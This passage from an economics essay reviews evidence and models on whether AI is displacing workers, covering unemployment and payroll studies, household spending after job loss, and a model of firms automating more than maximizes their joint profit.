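Surveys of recent graduates show less trouble. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. AI use was widespread by then. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Discouraged graduates may have stopped searching, which would leave them out of the official rate, so Fairlie and Wu also counted everyone who said they wanted a job. This raised the graduates'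 unemployment rate by almost two percentage points, but the adjusted rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

These results can be compatible. If employers hire fewer junior programmers but graduates find other work, perhaps at lower pay, the ADP gap would widen without a rise in unemployment. Surveys also cover far fewer people than payroll records, so they can miss small changes.

Danish data allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare workplaces by how they use AI. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Young workers' employment has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen report that in Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 update,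 the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, one would expect it to happen first in those workplaces.

### What the findings of "no effect" leave open

Meng and Chen found that quite a lot of displacement could have occurred without showing up in these studies, because people still use AI for only a small part of their work.

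In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1–6.3% of their work hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. In the surveys that Meng and Chen used for their main comparison, an hour of AI use saved about 22 minutes.

An employer can use the saved time to produce more, let people go home early, or employ fewer people. Meng and Chen call the extreme case *full conversion*, in which all the saved time turns into lower employment. If workers in an occupation spend 10% of their hours using AI, employment there would fall by about 10% × 0.36 = 3.6% under full conversion.

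In general they assume that

change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI

where q is the strength of the response. For small changes, the change in the logarithm is close to the percentage change. Under full conversion q is 0.36, and if employers don't cut any jobs it is 0. Meng and Chen then worked out which values of q fit the employment data. They did this for a Yale Budget Lab comparison of more and less exposed occupations, and for a similar one by Bharat Chandar, a co-author of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

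| Comparison | Largest q that fits the data | q under full conversion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Budget Lab | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

In each case, the data are consistent with both full conversion and no effect. The studies could not have distinguished between the two, so their results are not evidence that AI has destroyed jobs.

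This is because the predicted difference is so small. If an exposed group of occupations spends 8% of its hours on AI and another group spends 2%, full conversion predicts an employment gap of only about 2%. Occupations often grow or shrink by more than that for ordinary reasons. Meng and Chen also tried a different method on 686 occupations. With that method, the statistical error would have to fall by 51–64% for the same estimate to exclude full conversion.

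The calculation depends on some shaky assumptions. Nobody measured AI hours in each detailed occupation, so Meng and Chen assume that they are proportional to the exposure score. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rose much less than proportionally with exposure. If the same is true of individual occupations, the exposed and unexposed ones differ less in their AI use than the calculation assumes, and the studies rule out even less. Meng and Chen also assume that every occupation responds equally strongly, and they made several choices after seeing the results. Because 0.39 is so close to 0.36, a modest change in the method could reverse the conclusion for the Budget Lab comparison.

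The Danish evidence is more reassuring on this point. Meng and Chen estimate that 34–36% of the time saved by AI in Denmark has turned into lost jobs, if only young workers lose jobs. But this estimate relies on further assumptions about how much time the additional AI users save.

Converting the full 1.4–2.2% of US work hours into job cuts would eliminate roughly 2.3–3.6 million jobs. That is a serious loss, but it is well below the nearly nine million jobs lost in the 2007–2009 recession, and it would have built up over several years. Actual displacement could be higher, because the surveys ask employed people how much they use AI and so miss cases where, for example, a company replaces its whole customer service team with software.

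### Amodei and McCrory

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. McCrory also works for Anthropic, and the data he studied with Massenkoff showed no clear decline. Both could be right, since Amodei was talking about the years to 2030 and McCrory about what had happened so far, but their statements leave very different impressions of how urgent the problem is.

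In the payroll data, the gap for young workers in exposed jobs grew from 16% to 19% in nine months. At that pace, it would reach about 35% by May 2030. This projection is crude because the two versions of the study used somewhat different data, and a gap between occupations isn't the same as jobs destroyed. Even so, displacement would probably have to speed up considerably to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by then, as in Amodei's forecast.

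McCrory's findings cannot rule out such an acceleration. If Meng and Chen are right, the findings don't even rule out that AI has already displaced many workers. Anyone who finds Amodei's forecast plausible therefore needs a reason to expect the next few years to differ from the last few.

### Why the pace could change

One possible reason is that layoffs may follow adoption only after some time. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which compared headcounts at large companies from 2016 to 2025, raises this possibility. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect little hiring and little firing through 2027, with more displacement in the years after that. Cappelli expects any real replacement of workers to come slowly, because companies have to redesign the work first, which is messy and often expensive.

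Displacement could also be gradual up to some point and then sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, models this possibility. In the model, a firm's output depends on how skilled its members are and how well they work together.

Suppose a product requires both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The model combines a firm's average scores c and w into a measure of competence:

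competence = 2 ÷ (1/c + 1/w)

With this formula, a low score on one task sharply lowers the overall result, so either person alone gets only 1.8. Together they average 5 on each task, so the pair gets 5. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would beat either person alone but not the pair. This may be part of why AI can outscore individual people on test after test without displacing many of them.

Coordination is what makes the change sudden. Adding people to a firm lets them specialize, but they also spend more time in meetings and misunderstand one another more often. In the example, the size at which output per worker is highest is

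best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

Human specialists have a coordination score of 0.75, so they do best in firms of 6. At a score of 0.9 the best size is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 there is no best size, because every additional member makes the others more productive. Humans reach the limits of their attention and memory long before that point, but copies of one AI model can share everything they know, so they might not face the same limits.

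As long as AI works alongside people inside firms, it takes over jobs one at a time and employment changes gradually. Once AI systems coordinate well enough to run large firms without people, those firms can undercut human-run firms and drive them out of business. Everyone at a failed firm then loses their job, including people whose tasks AI had not taken over. The earlier gradual change in employment would give little warning of these losses.

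The model compares one market outcome with another as AI improves, but it doesn't estimate the time between them, so "sudden" here doesn't necessarily mean within months. Customers' existing contracts and licensing requirements in some industries could slow the change. The paper describes its formula for firm size as a little ad hoc and presents its scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. According to the paper, current AI systems also still coordinate badly. Thousands of AI agents already work in parallel on open mathematical problems, but OpenAI's researchers say it remains hard to get them to divide the work productively.

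### Fewer hires or more layoffs

AI can also displace workers mainly by reducing hiring, as it seems to have done for young Americans. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and choose the human if the cost is equal. They replace a worker with AI when the savings over 12 periods would exceed the cost of firing the worker.

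With the wage set at 1 and the firing cost at 2, an AI that costs 0.7 saves 12 × 0.3 = 3.6, so firms dismiss people. One that costs 0.9 saves only 1.2, so they don't. Unemployment nevertheless rises more when AI is expensive:

| Cost of AI relative to the wage | Rise in unemployment (points) | Layoffs per run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 9.2 | 0 |

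Cheap AI lowers firms' costs, so they expand and create openings, some of which go to people. Firms are smaller when AI is expensive, but AI still fills many of their openings because AI systems apply constantly while people find jobs slowly. In the last row, unemployment rises by 9.2 points even though nobody is dismissed, so a law against layoffs would not prevent that increase.

When AI costs 0.7, layoffs account for 7.2 of the 12.2 net jobs lost, and reduced hiring accounts for the other 5.0. About 94% of the laid-off workers eventually find another job. Unemployment is 8.3 points higher when AI first arrives, and the gap then narrows to 2.9 points before widening again to about 4.5.

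The parameters are invented, as Fofanah says, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real economy. Wages can't fall in the simulation, which removes one way for people to compete with AI. The result depends most on how much more firms can sell by cutting prices. If customers respond weakly, unemployment rises by 7.2 points even with cheap AI, and if they respond very strongly, the rise almost vanishes. But Fofanah holds customers' demand fixed, so people who lose their wages don't buy less from the firms. The expansion that saves most of the jobs therefore assumes that customers still have money to spend, which the sequencing argument disputes.

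## How much spending falls when people lose their jobs

When people lose their jobs, their households at first cut spending by much less than the lost pay, because unemployment benefits replace part of it, someone else in the household may still earn, and most people have at least a little money in the bank. They cut back more as their benefits and savings run out. In the town example, by contrast, the workers had an MPC of 1, so every dollar of lost wages was a dollar of lost sales.

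### From the layoff to the shops

The best American evidence comes from bank account data in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019). The study tracked about 182,000 households that had JPMorgan Chase accounts and received unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. It measured their monthly spending on nondurables, which include groceries, restaurant meals, fuel, clothing and utility bills.

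The average household in the sample spends $2,459 a month on these things before the layoff. When the job ends, its monthly income falls by $470 and its spending by $158, or about 6%. While unemployment benefits last, its spending falls by about another $20 each month. In most of the states studied, benefits stop after six months. If nobody in the household has found a job by then, it loses another $1,300 of monthly income and cuts its spending by a further $263. It then spends about $1,940 a month, about a fifth less than before the layoff.

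The last cut in spending includes necessities. Spending on groceries falls by 16%, drugstore purchases by 15% and out-of-pocket medical spending by 14%, while payments on loans, insurance and utilities change much less. Credit card borrowing makes up little of the difference, since balances rise by only about $20 a month.

The drop in spending when benefits end is odd, because people know the date months ahead and could save for it. Ganong and Noel could match the pattern only by assuming that about a third of the households still unemployed at that point give the future very little weight. Comparisons between states support the view that the money itself drives the spending. In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months, spending dropped after four months instead of six. In New Jersey, many people received their last paycheck and their first benefit payment in the same week, and they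 spent much of the extra money right away.

Across 20 states, an extra dollar of unemployment benefits raised nondurable spending by 27 cents within about a month. Total payments out of recipients' accounts rose by 83 cents, but that includes transfers to savings, so it is an upper limit on how much of the extra dollar people spent.

These figures probably understate the fall in spending. They leave out cars and furniture, which are the easiest purchases to postpone. They also cover only people who received benefits, and only 27% of unemployed American households did in 2015.

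Danish data cover a longer period and show how households make up for lost income. Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, combined records from Denmark's largest bank with government data for 2009–2016. Over the two years after a job loss, households cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost. They covered about 50% of the loss by saving less or drawing down savings, and about 10% with private transfers and other income. Extra work by a spouse and lower debt repayments each covered about 5%.

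Danish unemployment benefits can last two years, so an American family would probably have to cut back sooner than a Danish one. But savings delay the loss of sales in both countries, so the harm from a wave of layoffs could take several months to appear in spending figures.

### Why MPCs differ

Savings explain much of the difference between households. Ganong and Noel divided their sample into thirds by the ratio of each household's savings to its monthly spending. At the start of unemployment, households in the lowest third cut nondurable spending by 46 cents for each dollar of income lost, and those in the highest third cut it by 24 cents. The average was 35 cents.

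The Federal Reserve (2025) also found that consumer spending was less sensitive to wealth held by high-income people, which helps explain why spending recovered slowly after the 2007–2009 recession even as wealth grew. A family that already buys what it wants has little reason to change its spending when its shares rise or fall by 10%.

How much people cut their spending after losing a job also depends on what they expect their next job to pay. Someone who expects to be back at the same salary in three months can sensibly live on savings, but someone who expects to earn a quarter less for the rest of their career should cut back now.

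### Pay after a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied how job loss affected earnings in Pennsylvania, using quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. They looked at people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years. To exclude workers who quit or performed badly, they focused on firms whose employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. They compared people who left those firms with similar people who had kept their jobs.

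Six years after leaving their jobs, the displaced workers still earned 25% less than expected, with little sign of recovery after the third year. The losses began about three years before they left, perhaps because of shorter hours or temporary layoffs. Factory workers who found another manufacturing job lost about a fifth of their pay, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%. The sample excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without wages, so it probably misses some of the worst cases.

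National results are similar to those from Pennsylvania, even though the state's economy did very badly in the early 1980s. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 for men aged 50 or younger who had worked at least three years for a firm with 50 or more employees.

| Men displaced in a mass layoff | During an expansion | During a recession |
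|---|---:|---:|
| Loss of earnings in the first year | 25% | 39% |
| Loss 10–20 years later | about 10% | 15–20% |

They also added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later ones by 5% a year. A man displaced when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old pay, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8%. A layoff therefore costs a worker more when many others lose their jobs at the same time, which is the situation the sequencing argument describes.

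The 25% figure is for long-serving workers at shrinking firms. Most layoffs are less serious, so applying it to everyone who loses a job would exaggerate the damage. American employers laid off about 7% of their workers per quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, job losses involve little financial hardship.

Goldman Sachs economists studied job loss caused by technology, following more than 20,000 people over four decades. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that over ten years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of people who lost their jobs for other reasons. The cumulative losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers,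 who often moved into more analytical jobs. This is reassuring for today's office workers only if AI leaves enough of those jobs for them.

### Do the rich do half the spending?

Citrini's scenario relies on the claim that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. If that is true, laying off a few million well-paid people could badly hurt consumer demand.

The claim that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending seems to go back to Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics, but Moody's own estimates are below half. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported his estimate of 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025. Moody's later changed its method to reflect taxes, and its figure for 2025 as a whole is 45.8%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

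Moody's doesn't observe anyone's shopping. As Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains, it estimates how much each income group saves from Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows, and counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending:

spending = disposable income − estimated saving

If a group has $100 of income and appears to save $20, Moody's records $80 of spending. If the group actually saved $35, it spent $65, and nothing in the method would reveal the mistake.

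The economist Antoine Levy objected, according to Advisor Perspectives, that most estimates put the top 10%'s share of income after taxes and government transfers at only 30–37%. Since people with high incomes save more of their money, their share of spending should be even lower.

The top 10% accounted for 22.9% of spending in 2024, according to households' answers to the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey. That is probably too low, because rich people are reluctant to answer such surveys. Horwich also notes that the survey now captures less than 60% of the consumption recorded in the national accounts. An experimental government series that combines the two sources puts the share at 25.7% in 2023, slightly below its figure for 2000.

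Estimates for the top 20% also differ. Axios' *Economists are questioning the K-shaped narrative* (2026) cites Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, who finds that their share has held steady at 40% for the past 25 years. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, used a version of Moody's method that accounts for taxes and got 57% for 2020 to mid-2025, up from 53% in the 1990s. Zandi told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45% figure, though he insists the share has risen.

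The top 10% probably account for between 25% and 45% of spending, and Levy's argument gives reason to think the share is well below 45%. Many of them also live partly on profits, dividends or pensions, which they wouldn't lose in a layoff.

Hoham and Yang used a model of household saving to test the effects of greater concentration. They compared an economy based on 2022 household data with a less concentrated one based on 1998 data. The more concentrated economy suffered less when wages stagnated or unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, because people with large assets did more of the spending. It suffered more when returns on assets fell to zero. Heavy spending by the rich thus makes consumption slightly less dependent on jobs and more dependent on share prices, which is a danger in the later rounds of a slump.

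### An office job and a lower-paid job

An office worker usually has more pay to lose, which makes spending fall further, but also more savings to live on, which limits the fall. The example below uses invented pay and benefits to compare these effects. The spending cuts per dollar of lost income are the ones Ganong and Noel found for households with the least and the most savings.

| Per month | Lower-paid job | Office job |
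|---|---:|---:|
| Take-home pay lost | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| Income lost after benefits | $1,600 | $7,000 |
| Spending cut per dollar lost | $0.46 | $0.24 |
| Fall in spending | $736 | $1,680 |

Losing the office job reduces spending by more than twice as much as losing the other job, even though the office worker cuts back only about half as much per dollar of lost income. The effects would be equal only if the office worker cut spending by less than 11 cents per dollar lost. That seems unlikely for an ordinary manager with a mortgage, though it may be true of someone with a very large fortune. Unemployment benefits widen the gap because states cap them, so they replace a smaller share of a high salary.

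This office worker has to find $5,320 a month, so $32,000 in savings would last six months. Citrini's assumption that high earners can keep up appearances for two or three quarters is plausible for a household like this. A generous severance package or a spouse with a good job would make the savings last longer.

Per dollar of lost pay, though, layoffs of low-paid workers reduce sales more than layoffs of higher-paid workers. Applying a warehouse worker's marginal propensity to consume (MPC) to the office wages that AI might eliminate would therefore overstate the lost spending.

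### People who still have their jobs

Suppose a couple plans to buy a $35,000 car this year, but then one partner's employer announces that AI will let it shrink the department. They keep their old car, and the dealer loses a sale even though neither of them has lost any pay. Economists call this *precautionary saving*, which means saving more because future income is uncertain.

Many more people can fear a layoff than experience one, so even a small cut in spending by each worried worker could matter. Worry also spreads quickly. Davis and von Wachter found that workers' anxiety about their jobs closely follows actual job market conditions, and Gallup polls showed that this anxiety rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis.

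Dias da Silva, Rusinova and Weißler (2023), in *Consumption effects of job loss expectations*, found indirect evidence that people in the euro area cut spending when they expect to lose their jobs. People cut their consumption after losing a job unexpectedly, but the effect was weaker among those who had expected the loss, presumably because some of them had already cut back. This seems to conflict with the behavior of the Americans who failed to prepare for the end of their benefits, but a population can include both people who plan ahead and people who spend whatever comes in.

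*It's a feel-bad job market for high-earning professionals* (Axios, January 2026) reported that the highest-earning Americans were growing gloomier as the white-collar job market faltered. But Bank of America's higher-income customers increased their card spending faster than other groups did over the year to February 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. If fear of AI was reducing their spending, something else, such as rising share prices, more than offset it.

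### Places that lost factory jobs

Layoffs can also hurt businesses that have nothing to do with the technology, such as a diner near the plant. The best evidence on this comes from two earlier shocks, Chinese imports and industrial robots.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Some had specialized in goods like furniture or toys, which China came to export in huge quantities, and others in goods that China didn't export on that scale. They used Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in American demand. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points.

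Shops and services did not take in the people who had lost those jobs. Employment outside manufacturing showed no clear overall change and fell among people without a college education. Weekly wages outside manufacturing dropped by about 0.8%. A loss of customers could explain this drop, but so could former factory workers competing for service jobs, and the data can't fully separate the two. Government transfers rose by only about a tenth as much as wage income fell. In later work, the three economists found that local employment had still not recovered by 2019, although the surge in imports had leveled off around 2010.

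Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo took a similar approach in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), using robot adoption in Europe to help isolate the effect of the technology. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people employed by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, relative to other areas. That is roughly six jobs lost per robot, including jobs at local businesses whose sales fell.

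Multiplying six lost jobs per robot by the number of robots in the country would not give the national loss, because the method compares places with one another and misses effects they share. If robots in Detroit make cars cheaper, a family in Oregon has more money left for restaurants, and Oregon's gain makes Detroit look worse by comparison. Most of the profits also go to shareholders elsewhere in the country. The Federal Reserve won't cut interest rates to rescue one county, but it might for a national slump. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model with trade between areas to estimate the national effect, and got about 3.3 lost jobs per robot.

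Local figures can also understate the damage from a national loss of jobs. When a laid-off worker in Michigan doesn't buy a sofa from North Carolina, the lost job at the sofa factory doesn't appear in Michigan's figures. A depressed town can also keep selling to prosperous ones, and its residents can move there. If office work disappeared everywhere at once, there would be fewer prosperous places to sell to or move to. Local results therefore show that damage can spread and last, but they don't give a reliable national number.

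### If 5% of workers lost their jobs

A rough national estimate has to start from household behavior instead. It needs several assumptions:

- Consumer spending is 100, and workers' total take-home pay is 50. This is roughly the American proportion.
- The 5% who lose their jobs earned average pay, so they lose 2.5.
- The income replacement rate is either 20% or 60% over the first year. The low rate represents a slow job market in which many people get no benefits, and the high one represents broad benefits and quicker rehiring.
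- Displaced workers cut spending by 50 cents per dollar of income they don't replace. This lies between the 30 cents in Denmark and the upper limit of 83 cents in the American accounts.
- The owners' after-tax profits rise by the same 2.5, and they spend 10 cents of each extra dollar within the year.
- Nobody else changes their spending, and prices and interest rates stay the same.

The first-round fall in consumption is then

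fall = 2.5 × (1 − replacement rate) × 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.1

With a 20% replacement rate, this is 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75% of national consumption. With a 60% rate, it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25%. American consumers spend more than $20 trillion a year, so 0.75% is more than $150 billion.

The result is sensitive to the MPC of the displaced workers:

| Spending cut per dollar of unreplaced income | 20% of pay replaced | 60% of pay replaced |
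|---|---:|---:|
| $0.30 | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| $0.50 | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| $0.80 | 1.35% | 0.55% |

How much the owners spend matters just as much. If they spent 50 cents of each extra dollar, as in the town example, consumption in the middle row would rise at first, because the displaced workers would be living partly on savings and benefits. The increase couldn't continue once the savings were gone.

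If the people who lose their jobs are office workers on double the average pay, spending falls by almost the same amount as before. They lose 5 instead of 2.5, but with a marginal propensity to consume of 0.3 and a 20% replacement rate, the fall is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7%.

The fall in spending could double if people who keep their jobs also cut back for fear of losing them. If they account for 70% of consumer spending and cut theirs by 1%, total consumption falls by another 0.7%.

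Similar arithmetic casts doubt on Citrini's claim that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Suppose office workers take home two-thirds of all pay, or about 33 of the 50. If 2% of them lose their jobs, they lose about 0.67 in pay. Even if they replaced none of that income and cut only discretionary purchases, which make up a third of consumption, those purchases would fall by only 2%. For the fall to reach 3–4%, office workers who kept their jobs would have to cut back too.

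## Why firms might automate more than is good for them all

If layoffs reduce consumer spending, most of the lost sales would have gone to companies other than the one making the cuts, so the loss of sales gives that company little reason to hold back. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Block earns fees when shops take card payments, and the people it dismissed probably spend less in shops now. But Block handles only a small part of all card payments, so it saves their full salaries and loses almost nothing in fees.

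The loss of sales that one firm's layoffs impose on other firms is a *demand externality*. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that can see this danger clearly. In the model, they still automate more than would maximize their combined profit, so owners lose along with workers.

### How the model works

A number of identical firms, N, sell the same product. Each firm starts with the same number of jobs, and each job consists of one task. A firm chooses what share of its tasks, α, to give to AI, and the people who did those tasks lose their jobs. The other quantities are:

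- w, the wage for a task, and c, the cost of having AI do it. Automating the task saves s = w − c.
- k, the difficulty of fitting AI into the firm. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and once a firm has automated a share α, integrating the next task costs kα.
- λ, the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' product.
- η, the income replacement rate.

A worker who loses a job loses (1 − η)w of income and would have spent a fraction λ of it on the product. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by

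ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All the firms charge the same price and sell the same amount, so each gets 1/N of what customers spend. A firm that automates one more task saves s and loses only ℓ/N in sales. It goes on automating until integrating the next task would cost as much as the difference, which happens when kα = s − ℓ/N. So

share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

If the firms made the decision together, they would count the whole loss ℓ:

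share that maximizes joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Subtracting the second from the first gives

excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k

When a formula for the automated share gives less than 0 or more than 1, the firms automate nothing or everything.

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1, AI does a task for 0.3, and k is 1. Workers spend half of their income on the firms' product, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their pay. Then the saving per automated task, s, is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the spending lost per automated task, ℓ, is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.35. Each firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05, so it automates 0.7 − 0.05 = 65% of its tasks. Joint profit would be highest if each firm automated 0.7 − 0.35 = 35% of its tasks.

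| Per original job | 35% automated | 65% automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saved on wages, after paying for AI | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| Cost of integrating AI | −0.061 | −0.211 |
| Lost sales | −0.123 | −0.228 |
| Change in profit | +0.061 | +0.016 |

The firms still end up slightly better off than before, but they miss out on about three-quarters of the possible gain. Workers' average income, including whatever displaced workers recover, falls from 1 to 0.545. It would have fallen only to 0.755 if the firms had stopped automating at 35%.

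### Why foresight doesn't help

Suppose one firm's managers have read the paper and decide to stop at 35%. Whether that pays depends on the other six:

| Change in this firm's profit, per original job | Others automate 35% | Others automate 65% |
|---|---:|---:|
| It automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.029 |
| It automates 65% | +0.106 | +0.016 |

Automating 65% is better for a firm by 0.045, whatever the other firms do. A firm that automates less still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it gives up savings that would have helped cover the loss.

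A partial agreement would help a little. If four of the seven firms agreed to maximize their combined profit, they would automate 50% of their tasks while the other three stayed at 65%. The four would gain 0.028 per job instead of 0.016, but the three outsiders would gain 0.046, which gives firms a reason to stay out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily check how much of a rival's work AI does, which makes such an agreement hard to enforce.

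### The number of competitors

A monopolist would avoid the trap, since all the lost sales would be its own. As the number of firms grows, each bears a smaller part of the loss:

| Firms | Share automated | Change in profit per original job |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35% | +0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +0.046 |
| 7 | 65% | +0.016 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

When an industry has very many firms, competition wipes out the entire gain in profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the problem should be worst in industries with many small competitors and less severe among dominant technology companies.

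That conclusion is doubtful outside the model, because it depends on workers buying a lot of what their own industry makes. A company with a monopoly on accounting software would lose almost no sales by dismissing its programmers, because they spend almost none of their pay on accounting software. Grocers and car dealers would lose some sales instead. For λ to be anywhere near 0.5, the "sector" has to be something like all mass-market goods and services, and no company has a monopoly on those. So a real monopolist is nearly as free to ignore the damage as a small firm. This makes the externality harder to escape than the model implies, but also means that comparing concentrated industries with fragmented ones may not reveal it.

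### When automation is easy

If k is 0, integrating AI costs nothing and firms automate either everything or nothing. The model can then become a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Keep the other numbers but let AI cost 0.8 per task, so that automating it saves only 0.2:

| Change in this firm's profit, per original job | Others keep their workers | Others automate everything |
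|---|---:|---:|
| It keeps its workers | 0 | −0.30 |
| It automates everything | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Each firm is better off automating, whatever its rivals do. But when all seven automate, each saves 0.2 per job and loses 0.35 in sales, so they all end up worse off than if none had automated.

This happens only when the saving s is smaller than the lost sales ℓ, which in the example means that AI has to cost more than 65% of the wage. If it costs 0.3, as before, and integrating it is free, every firm automates everything and gains 0.35 per job. The prisoner's dilemma therefore arises when AI is only somewhat cheaper than people. An agent that does a manager's work for $200 a month, as in Citrini's scenario, is far too cheap to create that dilemma, unless the displaced managers would have spent nearly all their lost pay on the products of the firms that dismissed them.

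The cost of AI doesn't appear in the formula for excess automation. If that cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the first example, firms automate 85% of tasks when 55% would be best, so the excess is still 30 percentage points. Once the saving is large enough, firms would automate everything even if they acted together, so there would be no excess. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rightly warn against finding this reassuring, since workers would still have lost most of their income. The remaining problem would be who gets the money. The tax on automation that the two favor for the earlier stage would no longer correct anything, because firms would no longer be hurting one another's profits by automating too much.

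### How much pay workers get back

Whether firms automate too much depends on η. If people who lose their jobs replace all of their pay, η is 1, ℓ is 0, and firms automate the right amount, which is 70% of tasks in the first example. If they move to better-paid jobs, ℓ is negative and firms automate too little. With η at 1.2, automating a task raises total sales by 0.1, but the firm that does it gets only a seventh of that. Each firm therefore automates about 71% of its tasks, although 80% would maximize joint profit.

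The example's η of 0.3 is pessimistic by historical standards. The 39% first-year loss that Davis and von Wachter found for men displaced during recessions implies an η of about 0.6, even without counting unemployment benefits. Firms would then automate 67% of tasks when automating about half would be best, so the excess would be 17 percentage points instead of 30. With the 25% loss that displaced workers in Pennsylvania still had six years later, the excess would be 11 points.

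Past layoffs may be a poor guide if AI takes office jobs everywhere at once. Citrini's fictional product manager, who ends up driving for Uber, has an η of 0.25. The model can't show which of these numbers is right, because η is an input. The sequencing argument also depends on replacement income arriving late, but the model has no timeline. Firms all choose once, at the same moment, and then sell their goods. The model shows what firms would do if lost pay were not recovered, but it doesn't show that the recovery will be slow.

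### Lower prices, same production

In the basic model, production does not fall. A task yields one unit of output whether a person or a machine does it, so each firm makes the same amount after automating. When customers have less to spend, the price drops until they buy all that firms produce.

To see how far the price drops, suppose that people from outside the sector spend 0.6 on the product for each original job, while workers spend half their pay on it. Before automation, the price is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. When firms have automated 65% of tasks, it is about 0.87. A worker who kept the job can now afford 26% more of the product, while one who lost it and replaced 30% of the pay can afford only 38% as much as before. The amount of goods hasn't changed, and outside buyers get more of them for the same money.

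In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht used the same point against Citrini's spiral. He thinks the spiral does have a natural brake: "It's called prices." When supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. The layoff-trap model includes this brake, and all goods are sold. But the lower prices don't help the firms' profits, and they only slightly help someone whose pay has fallen by 70%.

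So the model describes lost profit and excess automation, not a slump, let alone a collapse. A slump would require something that keeps prices from falling far enough or makes lower prices harmful in themselves.

It is also debatable whether the lost profit is a loss to society. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call it a deadweight loss, meaning that nobody gains what the firms and workers lose. But part of the lost revenue is money that customers didn't have to pay. Economists call such an effect *pecuniary* and usually count it as a transfer from sellers to buyers.

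The model's measure of welfare makes this problem worse. It is a weighted sum of workers' incomes and firms' profits. If the two have equal weight, any automation in the example lowers the total, and the best policy would be to forbid an AI that does the work for 30% of a person's wage. That can't be right as a general rule. The measure leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices and the incomes of the people who sell and install the AI.

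### Changing the assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model in several ways to see whether the excess goes away.

The paper first considers AI that produces more than a person does. The extra output could make everyone richer, but it also gives firms another reason to automate, because a firm that produces more can take a larger share of the market. When all firms automate, their shares stay the same. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place.

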